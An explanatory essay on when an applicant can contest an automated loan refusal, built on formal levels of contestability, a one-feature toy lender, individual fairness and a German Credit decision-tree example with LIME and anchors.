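# Contesting an automated decision that is right for the applicant but wrong for similar applicants

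## How an automated credit decision can be right or wrong, and what it means to contest it

Many lenders leave decisions on loan applications to a statistical model. The model uses the facts the lender holds about an applicant to estimate how likely she is to repay, and the lender approves or refuses her according to that estimate. European Union data-protection law gives people a right to contest some of these decisions. To contest one effectively, an applicant needs a ground, and it is not obvious which facts about a model provide one.

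Suppose a bank correctly refuses an applicant, who then learns that its model makes a mistake about people almost identical to her. Can she contest her own refusal because the model is wrong about similar applicants? She might argue that this mistake gives her little reason to trust the model in her own case, while the bank might reply that it owed her a correct decision and she got one. Both answers depend on the words "mistake", "correct" and "similar", each of which has more than one meaning here. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines these words formally, and most of the definitions below come from it.

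### From recorded facts to a decision

A model's features are the recorded facts it uses about an applicant, such as income, age, existing debts and the size of the loan. Together, these facts place the applicant at one point in the space of possible applicants. Two people with identical features are at the same point, so the model treats them identically, even if they differ in other ways.

The model estimates the probability of repayment from the features. The lender approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold and refuses it otherwise. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. If the score is a probability of repayment, the lender refuses the loan.

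The lender has to choose the threshold, because data alone cannot determine it. Suppose a loan earns the lender 10 when the borrower repays and costs it 40 when she defaults. At a repayment probability *p*, the lender expects to make 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.80. A lender with thinner margins needs a higher threshold, and one willing to take losses to win customers can use a lower one. Philosophers of science discuss this kind of choice under the name inductive risk. Anyone who acts on uncertain evidence has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this an ethical decision, but only in the thin sense that the lender commits itself to a maxim, which may or may not be morally justified.

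### Three standards for one refusal

One can hold the lender's decision against three different things.

The first is the actual outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to approve her exactly when *y* is 1, because the lender is trying to lend to people who repay.

The second is the true probability of repayment given her features, *p*(*x*). The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if *p*(*x*) exceeds the lender's own threshold, τ, and to refuse her otherwise.

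The third standard is the model's estimate, *p̂*. An automated lender decides by applying the threshold to *p̂*, so its decisions always meet this standard unless the software fails. They can still fail the other two, because the estimate may be poor or the features on file may differ from the real ones.

A small example shows how the three differ. Take 100 applicants at exactly the same point, of whom 70 would repay. Their true probability of repayment is 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the epistemically correct decision is to refuse all 100. If our applicant is one of the 70, her refusal is epistemically correct even though she would have repaid. The lender has not been careless, because at the margins above, lending to the whole group would earn it 700 and lose it 1,200, and nothing in its records distinguishes the 70 from the 30.

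Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains why such a number can be much more useful to the lender than to the applicant. Good probabilities let their user predict how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. That is enough for someone who values every event in the set equally, as a lender does with 100 identical loans, but the applicant cares only about her own loan.

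If the model estimates a probability of 0.73 when the true probability is 0.70, the estimate is slightly off but the refusal is still epistemically correct. The refusal would also be correct if the model had estimated 0.20, which is off by 0.50. An estimate of 0.81 would be much closer to the truth but would produce the wrong decision. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the estimate falls, so it can be right even when the estimate is badly wrong.

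The second standard attracts two objections. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) discusses an old one about young offenders. It holds that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because whether he does depends on the causes at work in his own life. On this view, only the actual outcome is about the applicant. But a lender doesn't know the outcome when it decides, so it has to act on something it can estimate. If it refuses the loan, nobody ever observes the outcome, because the applicant has nothing to repay.

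Höltgen himself objects to the word "true". He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of which facts to use. His example is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie. That figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different figure. Similarly, if the bank also recorded whether people pay their rent on time, our applicant would join a different group of 100, of whom perhaps 90 would repay.

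Freiesleben and colleagues partly allow for this, because they define epistemic correctness relative to a set of features. "True probability" must therefore be read throughout as the true probability given what the lender records. In practice, with twenty features, hardly any two applicants have the same values for all of them, so nobody can assemble the 100 and count. Both the lender and anyone who wants to prove the lender wrong have only an estimate of *p*(*x*).

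### Errors close by

"Almost identical people" also needs a definition. An applicant's neighbourhood contains every combination of features within a chosen distance ε of her own, whether or not a real applicant has that combination. The almost identical people in the opening question may therefore be hypothetical inputs to the model.

Applying this definition requires two choices. The first is how to measure distance, for instance whether a year of age counts for more than 500 euros of income. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that there is a sensible general measure of similarity, because what counts as similar depends so much on context. The second is the value of ε. If ε is large enough, any imperfect model will have an error in the neighbourhood.

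Freiesleben and colleagues use neighbourhoods to distinguish four levels at which something can be wrong. The examples in the table still use the 0.80 threshold.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision differs from what the person's actual outcome calls for | The lender refuses her; she would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision differs from the epistemically correct one for her | The model estimates 0.73; her true probability is 0.85 |
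| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for at least one point in her neighbourhood, possibly not her own | Her refusal is correct; at a nearby point the model estimates 0.82 and approves, where the true probability is 0.71 |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for at least one point in her neighbourhood | At a nearby point the model estimates 0.75 where the truth is 0.72; refusal is correct there too |

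The applicant in the opening question is in the third row. The model's error in that row may be to approve a similar applicant it should refuse, as in the example, or to refuse one it should approve.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, as long as the file is accurate, each of the lower three levels implies the one beneath it. The reverse does not hold. The top level, normative contestability, is outside this chain. For example, a model might refuse a woman whose true probability of repaying is 0.85 but who would in fact default. The actual outcome supports the refusal, although her features called for approval. Normative contestability heads the table because it gives the strongest ground for reversal, even though none of the lower levels follows from it. The bottom level excludes almost nobody, because a model fitted to a finite set of past loans will rarely match the true probability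 at every point nearby.

On the opening question, they hold that the two lower levels cannot justify overturning a decision, because the decision about the applicant can be correct even when decisions about similar applicants are wrong.

All four levels take the lender's aims and threshold as given. An applicant who argues that 0.80 is too cautious is disputing the lender's values. Facts about her finances or the model's accuracy would not settle that dispute, and if she won, the threshold would change for every applicant. A complaint of discrimination likewise appeals to norms that the lender did not choose. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such challenges but set them aside. They work from the lender's own standards because most disputes over automated decisions end in negotiation, not in court, and a lender that wants customers who repay has a motive to reverse a refusal shown to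 be mistaken. This approach gives applicants no way to contest a threshold that is itself unreasonable.

### Contesting a decision and planning for the next one

Contesting a decision means claiming that it was wrong. Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time, given on the assumption that the present one is right. People confuse the two partly because the same information can be used for both.

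That piece of information is usually a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in the features that would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. The applicant can use this explanation for recourse by finding better-paid work and applying again. If all goes well, she gets the loan and is also a safer borrower. To contest the decision, she can instead treat the explanation as evidence about the model and ask whether $5,000 ought to have made the difference. Stewart expresses this contrast as two questions, "Why this decision?" and "Was it correct?". Knowing that she scored 0.73 against 0.80 helps an applicant answer only the first.

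Recourse and contesting also put the parties in different positions. In Huang and Grote's account, recourse is cooperative, since both sides accept the decision and the lender explains how to do better. Contesting is adversarial, since the applicant suspects an error and the lender may prefer that she not find it. An exposed error can reduce trust in the lender or lead to a claim for damages. Freiesleben and colleagues model a friendlier case, in which the applicant wants to show that she will repay and the lender wants to know it, but they concede that many real disputes are different. The difference matters a good deal for evidence, because an adversarial lender that chooses which explanation to hand over can choose one that reveals nothing.

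Others use "contestability" more broadly. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) includes challenges to a system's design before it has decided about anyone. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no consensus on what the word means. The opening question needs only the narrow sense, in which one person challenges one past decision about herself.

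European law recognises that narrow sense in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the company relies on the person's consent, or needs the decision for a contract with her, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to have a human at the company intervene, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". It lists no grounds on which a contest succeeds, and Lyons and colleagues point out that nothing specifies how the company should review the decision.

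The wording of Article 22 may change, because the EU is negotiating a package of amendments to its digital laws, the Digital Omnibus. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, that month's compromise text kept the article's structure, a prohibition with limited exemptions. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the present Article 22 still applies.

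### Enough to start a review, enough to reverse a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for an applicant's evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their own account uses the lower, triggering standard, so someone must review the decision if the applicant shows a serious possibility of error. What counts as serious depends on the law or practice in the field. They use "revoking" a decision to include reconsidering, correcting or rerunning it.

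Freiesleben and colleagues mostly discuss the higher standard. When they call errors in the neighbourhood insufficient, they mean insufficient to overturn a decision, and they grant that such errors may be a starting point for a challenge. The two papers can therefore seem to disagree more than they do. An error in the neighbourhood might get an applicant a review of her file without overturning the refusal.

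A nearby error does not necessarily meet even the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues call it a very weak signal, because most models err somewhere. If nearly every refused applicant could point to such an error, a reviewer would learn almost nothing about this applicant from finding one, and a lender that accepted it as a trigger would have to review almost every refusal. A reviewer learns more about the applicant from a nearby error when errors are rare or concentrated around her own data point.

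## A lender with one feature: two applicants with the same evidence and different claims

Freiesleben and colleagues invent a lender whose every error is visible. They need such a lender to find out how much a nearby error reveals about an applicant's own refusal, and no real one exists.

The lender records one number, *x*, about each applicant, and applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant repays if *x* plus a random number between 0 and 1 is at least 1. Someone at 0.2 repays only if the random number is 0.8 or more, which happens 20% of the time. In general, an applicant's true probability of repayment is *x*. The threshold is 0.5, so the epistemically correct decision is to approve everyone above 0.5 and refuse everyone else.

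The lender's model estimates 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* from 0.5 up, so its estimate falls as applicants in the upper half get safer. The lender approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75, where the estimate exceeds 0.5. It wrongly approves those between 0.25 and 0.5 and wrongly refuses those from 0.75 up, which together make up half of all applicants. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, but this lender would then earn nothing, the same as if it approved applicants at random. The lender is useful only as a counterexample. To show that some piece of evidence does not prove a decision wrong, we only need one applicant who has the evidence and whose decision is right.

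### Two refusals with the same score

Call the applicant at 0.2 Anna and the applicant at 0.8 Ben.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded feature | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lender's decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nearby point that the lender approves | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Model's estimate there | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Epistemically correct decision | Refuse | Approve |
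| Share of the neighbourhood decided wrongly | 25% | 75% |

The table uses 0.26 as the approved point near Anna. Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, but the model's estimate there is exactly 0.5, and their lender approves only above 0.5.

A letter giving the score, the threshold and the size of the change needed would be the same for both applicants, because each scored 0.40 and would have scored 0.52 after a change of 0.06. Yet Anna's refusal is correct, though only by luck, while Ben's is wrong. The change is upward for Anna and downward for Ben, but a reader can't interpret that difference without knowing which end of the scale is safer.

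The last row uses a radius of 0.1. Anna's neighbourhood runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and the lender errs in the quarter of it above 0.25. Ben's runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and the lender errs in the three quarters of it from 0.75 up. With this lender, if most decisions in an applicant's neighbourhood are wrong, the applicant's own decision is wrong too, but only because the lender's right and wrong decisions come in bands wider than the neighbourhood. If the bands were narrower, a correct refusal could have mostly wrong decisions around it. Anyone who can calculate the share of wrong decisions already knows the true probability at every point nearby, including Ben's own.

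### Why an error about the applicant is also an error nearby

Epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which in turn implies inaccuracy. Suppose the lender's decision about an applicant is epistemically incorrect. Her own point is at distance zero from itself, so it belongs to her neighbourhood however small the radius, and the neighbourhood contains at least one wrong decision. Now suppose only that the lender decides wrongly at some point in the neighbourhood. A decision is wrong when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the two cannot be equal at that point and the estimate there is inaccurate.

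The applicant's file has to be accurate because the neighbourhood is drawn around her recorded features. If the record is wrong, her real features may lie outside that neighbourhood, and the lender could decide correctly at every point in it and still be wrong about her.

The invented lender also shows why neither implication holds in reverse. Anna's own decision is correct, but a nearby applicant, at 0.26, gets a wrong one. An applicant at 0.6 has inaccurate estimates all around her but no wrong decisions nearby. The lender correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, although the model's estimate at 0.55 is 0.9. The estimate is exact at only two points on the scale, 0 and two thirds, so every applicant has an inaccurate estimate nearby.

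A nearby error is still some evidence that a refusal is wrong. Half of the applicants this lender refuses should have had the loan. Suppose a refused applicant learns from someone who knows the true probabilities that the lender errs somewhere within 0.1 of her. This is true of all the refused applicants from 0.75 up, and of those between 0.15 and 0.25. The lender was wrong to refuse 71% of this group, so the news raises the chance that her own refusal is wrong from 50% to 71%. Huang and Grote argue that flawed patterns around a person's data are evidence that he is among the cases a model gets wrong, and here they are right. But the other 29% of the group are like Anna, whom the lender was right to refuse despite its errors nearby.

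### When similar applicants call for the same decision

In practice nobody tells an applicant where the errors are. At best, she learns from a counterfactual explanation that the lender would have decided differently about someone slightly different. To infer an error from that, she needs a further premise. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the obvious one, which they call the continuity rule. Under this rule, the correct decision is the same for any two people whose recorded features are very similar.

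Their Theorem 1 states that if the continuity rule holds for an applicant and her counterfactual, and the two are less than ε apart, then her decision is somewhere contestable. This follows because the lender approves one of the pair and refuses the other, while the correct decision is the same for both. Exactly one of the lender's decisions is therefore wrong. The error is either at her own point or at the counterfactual, which is less than ε away, so her neighbourhood contains it.

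The proof does not show which of the two decisions is wrong. The rule holds for Anna and the point at 0.26, where refusing both is correct but the lender approves at 0.26. It also holds for Ben and the point at 0.74, where approving both is correct but the lender refuses Ben.

In this example, the counterfactual adds no information about whether a refusal is wrong. The refused applicants with an approved point less than 0.1 away are those between 0.15 and 0.25, whom the lender refuses correctly, and those between 0.75 and 0.85, whom it refuses wrongly. The two groups are the same size, so the chance that one of these refusals is wrong is 50%, the same as for any other refused applicant, even though the continuity rule holds for every pair of refused applicant and nearby approved point.

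The lender has repayment records that would separate Anna from Ben, because it lent to people at 0.26 and at 0.74. About 74% of those at 0.74 repaid, so approving them was correct. Since exactly one decision in Ben's pair is wrong, it must be his refusal. Only about 26% of those at 0.26 repaid, so lending to them was the mistake and refusing Anna was correct. Similar applicants' repayment records can therefore show whether an applicant's own decision was right, provided that the continuity rule holds for the pair. The theorem is about explanations of the model, which don't contain these records. However, applicants don't normally see the records, and a lender with twenty features may have very few borrowers close to any one applicant.

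### Neighbours on either side of a correct boundary

The continuity rule cannot hold for every pair of similar applicants. Ten steps of 0.06 lead from Anna's 0.20 to Ben's 0.80, through 0.26, 0.32 and so on. If the rule held for all pairs less than 0.1 apart, no step would change the correct decision, so it would be the same for Anna and Ben. But their correct decisions differ. The rule fails between 0.50 and 0.56, where the correct decision changes from refusal to approval.

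The same argument can be made against any lender that approves some applicants and refuses others, as long as a series of small differences connects the two groups. A lender with perfect estimates would refuse an applicant at 0.49, approve one at 0.51, and be right both times. The refused applicant could point to the approved one, but the comparison would not show an error.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a sharp break can be justified, as between applicants aged 17 and 18, who differ in their legal capacity to take out a loan. That case is easy because an applicant's legal status changes on their 18th birthday. Between 0.49 and 0.51, however, the probability of repayment rises only slowly and happens to cross the lender's threshold.

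Treating similar applicants alike does not guarantee correct decisions either. The invented lender's model gives applicants at 0.48 and 0.52 the same estimate, 0.96, and the lender approves both. The approval at 0.48 is a mistake, but a check for inconsistent treatment would not detect it.

So an applicant who relies on continuity has to show that the correct boundary does not run between her and her neighbour. Ben has a good argument because, if 74% of borrowers at 0.74 repay, the boundary can separate him from them only if repayment drops to 50% or less within a distance of 0.06. An applicant whose approved neighbours repay 51% of the time does not have this argument.

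Legal scholars have debated sharp boundaries too. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a relationship smooth when gradual changes in the input cause gradual changes in the output, as with a dimmer switch. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, says the law is full of "bumpy" relationships, in which a tiny change can drastically change the result. A lender can smooth its decisions a little by varying the interest rate or the size of the loan, but at some point it has to either approve or refuse the loan.

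### Treating similar people similarly

A lender could also smooth its decisions by making them partly random. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose a standard of this kind, now known as individual fairness. They require that

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is the distance between two people, *M*(*x*) gives the chances of each outcome for person *x*, and *D* measures how far two sets of chances differ. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If distance is the difference in the recorded number, Anna's chance of approval may differ from that of someone at 0.26 by at most six percentage points. The invented lender exceeds this limit because it always rejects Anna and always approves the person at 0.26.

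Every sharp threshold breaks the condition this way. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) describes how, as two scores approach a threshold from opposite sides, the distance between them shrinks to zero but the gap in treatment does not. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses a weaker requirement, due to Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, which limits the gap only for pairs within a chosen distance. A sharp threshold breaks that version too, as the chain of small steps from Anna to Ben shows. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who can change their features at a cost, and proves that under certain conditions no fixed threshold is individually fair, but a randomised one can be.

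A lender in the one-feature example could satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition by approving each applicant with probability *x*, which would give Ben an 80% chance and Anna a 20% chance. Even if it knew the true probabilities, it would make the epistemically incorrect decision a quarter of the time. It would also earn a third less than a lender that used the same knowledge with a sharp threshold. No other rule that meets the condition with this distance would earn more than approving with probability *x*.

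Anna has a different kind of complaint under individual fairness. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. The pair at 0.20 and 0.26 is such evidence, and Anna can present it without knowing anyone's true probability of repayment. But it proves unequal treatment, which the lender can remove by refusing the applicant at 0.26. Given its own aims, the lender ought to do that, so Anna would still have no loan even if her complaint succeeded.

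The complaint also depends on an agreed measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They give the credit score as one example of a measure already in use, but it would be a poor choice in a dispute about the score itself. Anna and Ben both score 0.40, so the lender's score treats them as identical, although he is four times as likely to repay.

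Others doubt that an agreed measure of similarity is available. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), defining one would seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct". In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), Fleisher objects that measuring similarity first requires moral judgments about which features matter, and that for many tasks the relevant values have no common scale. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning such a measure from observed data, without further context, as an ill-posed problem.

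An applicant can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing from the lender's own aims. The lender cares about repayment, so two applicants are similar for its purposes if their true probabilities of repayment are close. But applying that measure directly requires knowing the probabilities in dispute, so in practice the parties have to use distances between recorded features instead.

### Which neighbours count

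A lender that uses one feature can calculate distance by subtraction, but with several features, someone has to decide how to combine them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that features rarely have scales that can be converted into one another.

An experiment by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, shows how much the choice of distance measure can matter. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of several students, they searched for the nearest hypothetical student whose predicted grade was average. For one student with a below-average prediction, a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search gave a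 different neighbour under each of three distance measures.

| Distance measure | Neighbour's grade average | Neighbour's exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unadjusted | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the neighbour in the top row could not exist. The unadjusted measure treats one point of grade average the same as one point on the exam, so a change to an absurd grade looks small. For another student, the same measure produced a grade average of −1.6. The adjusted measures gave plausible neighbours. Wachter and colleagues suggest absolute differences as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

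The radius matters even with a single feature. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a refusal is wrong when the refused applicant knows there is an error within the radius.

| Radius | Anna's neighbourhood decided wrongly | Ben's neighbourhood decided wrongly | Chance that a refusal with an error nearby is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% | 71% |
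| 0.20 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a radius of 0.05, Anna has no nearby error to cite. With a radius of 0.30, every refused applicant has one, so it no longer distinguishes her from Ben. Whoever sets the radius therefore decides whether Anna's refusal counts as contestable. A small radius makes the evidence stronger, but it also leaves fewer past borrowers who could be used to show that the lender erred.

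Finally, a nearby point may describe an applicant who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and consider this at least as important as closeness. It matters even more to someone alleging an error, because if no one could have that combination of features, there is no true probability of repayment at that point, and so no correct decision for the lender to have missed. Using real applicants as neighbours would avoid the problem, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that it raises privacy concerns, since the applicant would see someone else's file.

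## An applicant refused 1,344 marks who would have been granted 1,382

With an invented lender, the true probability of repayment is known. To see similar conflicts in real records, Freiesleben and colleagues trained two models on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The data give 20 features for each loan, such as its amount, its length in months and the borrower's savings, and record whether the borrower kept to the contract, which 700 did and 300 did not. Researchers still use the data. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey of 200 datasets in algorithmic fairness research, in which this one was the third most used.

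### Two decision trees

Both models are decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants into small groups through a series of questions, such as whether the loan runs for more than 31.5 months, and predicts the most common outcome among past borrowers in each group. One tree was limited to three questions in a row. The other had no limit and grew to a depth of 16. A tree without a limit normally keeps splitting until every group contains only good or only bad loans, so its estimated probability of repayment is always 0 or 1, and the choice of threshold makes no difference.

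Freiesleben and colleagues trained the trees on 800 loans and tested them on the other 200. They report each tree's accuracy and the share of good payers it refused, and the remaining figures can be calculated from those.

| On 200 test loans | Unlimited tree | Three-question tree | Approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Good payers refused, of 140 | 37 | 10 | 0 |
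| Bad payers approved, of 60 | 27 | 44 | 60 |

The unlimited tree is less accurate than approving everyone, and 37 of the 70 people it refused did repay. Freiesleben and colleagues chose it as an example of a model that overfits, meaning it has learned accidents of its training data.

Accuracy is a poor measure for a lender, though, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. *German Credit data* (Hofmann, 1994) counts approving a bad payer as five times worse than refusing a good one. On that scale, the errors total 172 for the unlimited tree, 230 for the three-question tree, 300 for approving everyone, and only 140 for refusing everyone. No bank would use either tree, so the examples below show what kinds of conflict can arise but are little evidence of how often they arise in real lending.

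### Thirty-eight marks more

For every applicant whom the unlimited tree refused, Freiesleben and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a single feature that would have led to approval. They then picked the applicant who needed the smallest change of all. She had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved her for 1,382, a difference of about a seventieth of a standard deviation. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the published amounts are an unknown monotonic transformation of the actual amounts in marks. The transformation preserves the order of the loans, so 1,382 is the larger loan, but nobody can say by how many marks.

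This pair conflicts with the continuity rule, since two nearly identical applications get different answers. It also conflicts with the expectation that asking for more money should not help, which is the kind of expectation Freiesleben and colleagues call a monotonicity rule. Under such a rule, if two applicants differ only in a feature that counts in favour of repayment, the applicant with more of it has at least as high a true probability of repayment. For a feature that counts against repayment, such as the size of the loan, the order is reversed. Such rules can fail. For example, higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but a very high income may come from volatile self-employment.

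An applicant who can't see inside the model could use LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) to look for a monotonicity conflict. LIME generates many made-up applicants close to the real one and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the model's estimates, with one weight for each feature. A positive weight means that, close to this applicant, higher values of the feature tend to go with higher estimates. For the applicant refused 1,344 marks, LIME gave the loan amount a weight of +0.0614, which is the wrong sign if larger loans are riskier.

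The wrong sign could simply mean that the formula fits the model badly. Theorem 2 therefore includes a condition on the fit. It assumes that the features of the made-up applicants vary independently, that all of these applicants lie within the neighbourhood, and that the monotonicity rule holds for feature *k*. If the weight *w* on that feature has the wrong sign, the model's estimate is wrong for at least one point in the neighbourhood, provided that

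average of (*g*(*x*) − *p̂*(*x*))² < variance of *w* · *x*ₖ

Here *g* is LIME's formula and *p̂* is the model's estimate, so the left side is the average squared gap between the two. The right side is the amount of variation that feature *k* contributes to the formula. If the model were exactly right everywhere nearby, its estimates would never rise as the loan grew. A formula that rises with the loan would then fit those estimates worse than one that ignored the loan amount, and its average squared gap would be at least as large as the right side. If the gap is smaller, the estimates must rise with the loan somewhere, and they are wrong there.

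The theorem is about estimates, and wrong estimates can still produce correct decisions. The invented lender's applicant at 0.6 is Freiesleben and colleagues' Counterexample 2. The estimates all around her are inaccurate, but no decisions nearby are wrong. LIME's formula fits the model perfectly there, yet its weight on *x* is −2 even though applicants get safer as *x* rises.

The paper doesn't report how well LIME's formula fitted the tree around the German applicant, so Theorem 2 may not apply to her. If the weight is per standard deviation of the loan amount, and the made-up amounts vary by about one standard deviation, the theorem requires the average squared gap between the formula and the tree's estimates to be below 0.0614², or roughly 0.004. A linear formula will rarely come that close to estimates that jump between 0 and 1, unless nearly all the made-up applicants get the same decision.

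A weight of 0.0614 is also hard for her to use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes studies in which people were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME and similar methods. Górski thinks lenders owe applicants a justification, meaning facts and reasons that support the decision, and that an account of the model's inner workings is no substitute.

### The lender has to give up one of its answers

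The applicant doesn't need LIME, because she has two decisions from the model itself, a refusal at 1,344 marks and an approval at 1,382 with everything else unchanged. Freiesleben and colleagues notice that this pair breaks the monotonicity rule as well as the continuity rule, but they treat it only as a sign of an error somewhere nearby. I think the pair supports a stronger argument.

 It runs as follows.

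If approving her for 1,382 marks would be correct, her true probability of repaying that loan is above the threshold. If a smaller loan is no riskier, her probability of repaying 1,344 marks is at least as high, so the refusal is wrong. To defend the refusal, the lender must therefore either admit that its model would have been wrong to approve the larger loan or explain why the smaller one is riskier.

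LIME alone gives her much less support. Its weight describes a trend in the estimates, and at 0.6 such a trend had the wrong sign although every decision was right. Here at least one actual decision is wrong, and that conclusion doesn't rely on an approximation. The argument also answers the lender's best reply to a continuity complaint, that the correct boundary happens to run between the two applications. If smaller loans are no riskier, a correct boundary between them would mean refusing the larger loan, not the smaller one.

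For the invented lender, the monotonicity rule distinguishes Ben from Anna, which the continuity rule could not do. The lender refused Ben, at 0.80, but approved a riskier applicant at 0.74. Anna, at 0.20, can't point to any riskier applicant whom the lender approves. Among the applicants this lender refused, the ones who can make Ben's argument are exactly those it refused wrongly.

That result depends on where this lender makes its mistakes. Suppose it also refused everyone between 0.40 and 0.50. An applicant at 0.45 could then point to a riskier applicant at 0.38 whom the lender approves, but refusing her would still be correct, because the mistake is the approval at 0.38. So the German applicant still has to show that approving 1,382 is right. Otherwise the lender could call that approval the error and leave her without a loan. She could test this by applying for 1,382, since the lender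 could hardly call the larger loan a mistake after paying it out.

The lender can also dispute the monotonicity rule. The University of Hamburg's codebook for the same loans, *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, gives the percentages of good and bad loans in each size class, from which one can work out the counts.

| Loan amount | Good loans | Bad loans | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
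| Up to 500 | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 64 | 34 | 35% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 139 | 51 | 27% |
| 1,500 to 2,500 | 172 | 59 | 26% |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | 200 | 75 | 27% |
| 5,000 to 7,500 | 68 | 34 | 33% |
| 7,500 to 10,000 | 26 | 20 | 43% |
| Over 10,000 | 16 | 24 | 60% |

Large loans went bad more often, as the rule would suggest. But loans of 500 to 1,000 went bad more often than loans of 1,000 to 5,000. Both of the applicant's amounts fall in the class from 1,000 to 1,500, so the table can't settle her case. It also doesn't refute the rule, because the rule compares people who are alike in everything except loan amount, and borrowers in different rows may differ in many ways.

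A smaller loan could go with a higher risk even when everything else on file is equal. Any given person would surely find 1,344 marks easier to repay than 1,382, but the true probability describes everyone with the same recorded features, and people who ask for small sums may differ from the rest in ways the bank doesn't record. Income is one likely difference. One of the 20 features is the borrower's instalments as a percentage of disposable income, recorded in broad bands. If two borrowers have loans of the same length and pay the same percentage, the one with the larger loan has the higher income, and may well be safer. This effect should be tiny for a difference of 38 marks, but a lender could fairly object on these grounds to a comparison with a loan of 5,000.

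### A sufficient reason for approval

Freiesleben and colleagues consider a third kind of explanation, an anchor, which is a set of conditions that practically fixes the model's decision near the applicant. Its precision is the share of nearby made-up applicants meeting the conditions who get the same decision she did.

Their example is an applicant whom the three-question tree refused but who repaid. The anchor is a loan of more than 31.5 months and a checking-account code of 1.5 or less. It covers 83 training loans, and the tree predicts that all of them are bad. They contrast this with a reason rule, which names features that are sufficient for a decision. Under their rule, the lender should approve applicants with loans of more than 31 months and a savings code of at least 3. It covers 29 training loans, 10 of which also meet the anchor's conditions, so the tree refuses ten applicants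 who should be approved under this rule. They stipulate the rule for illustration and don't report how many of the 29 borrowers repaid.

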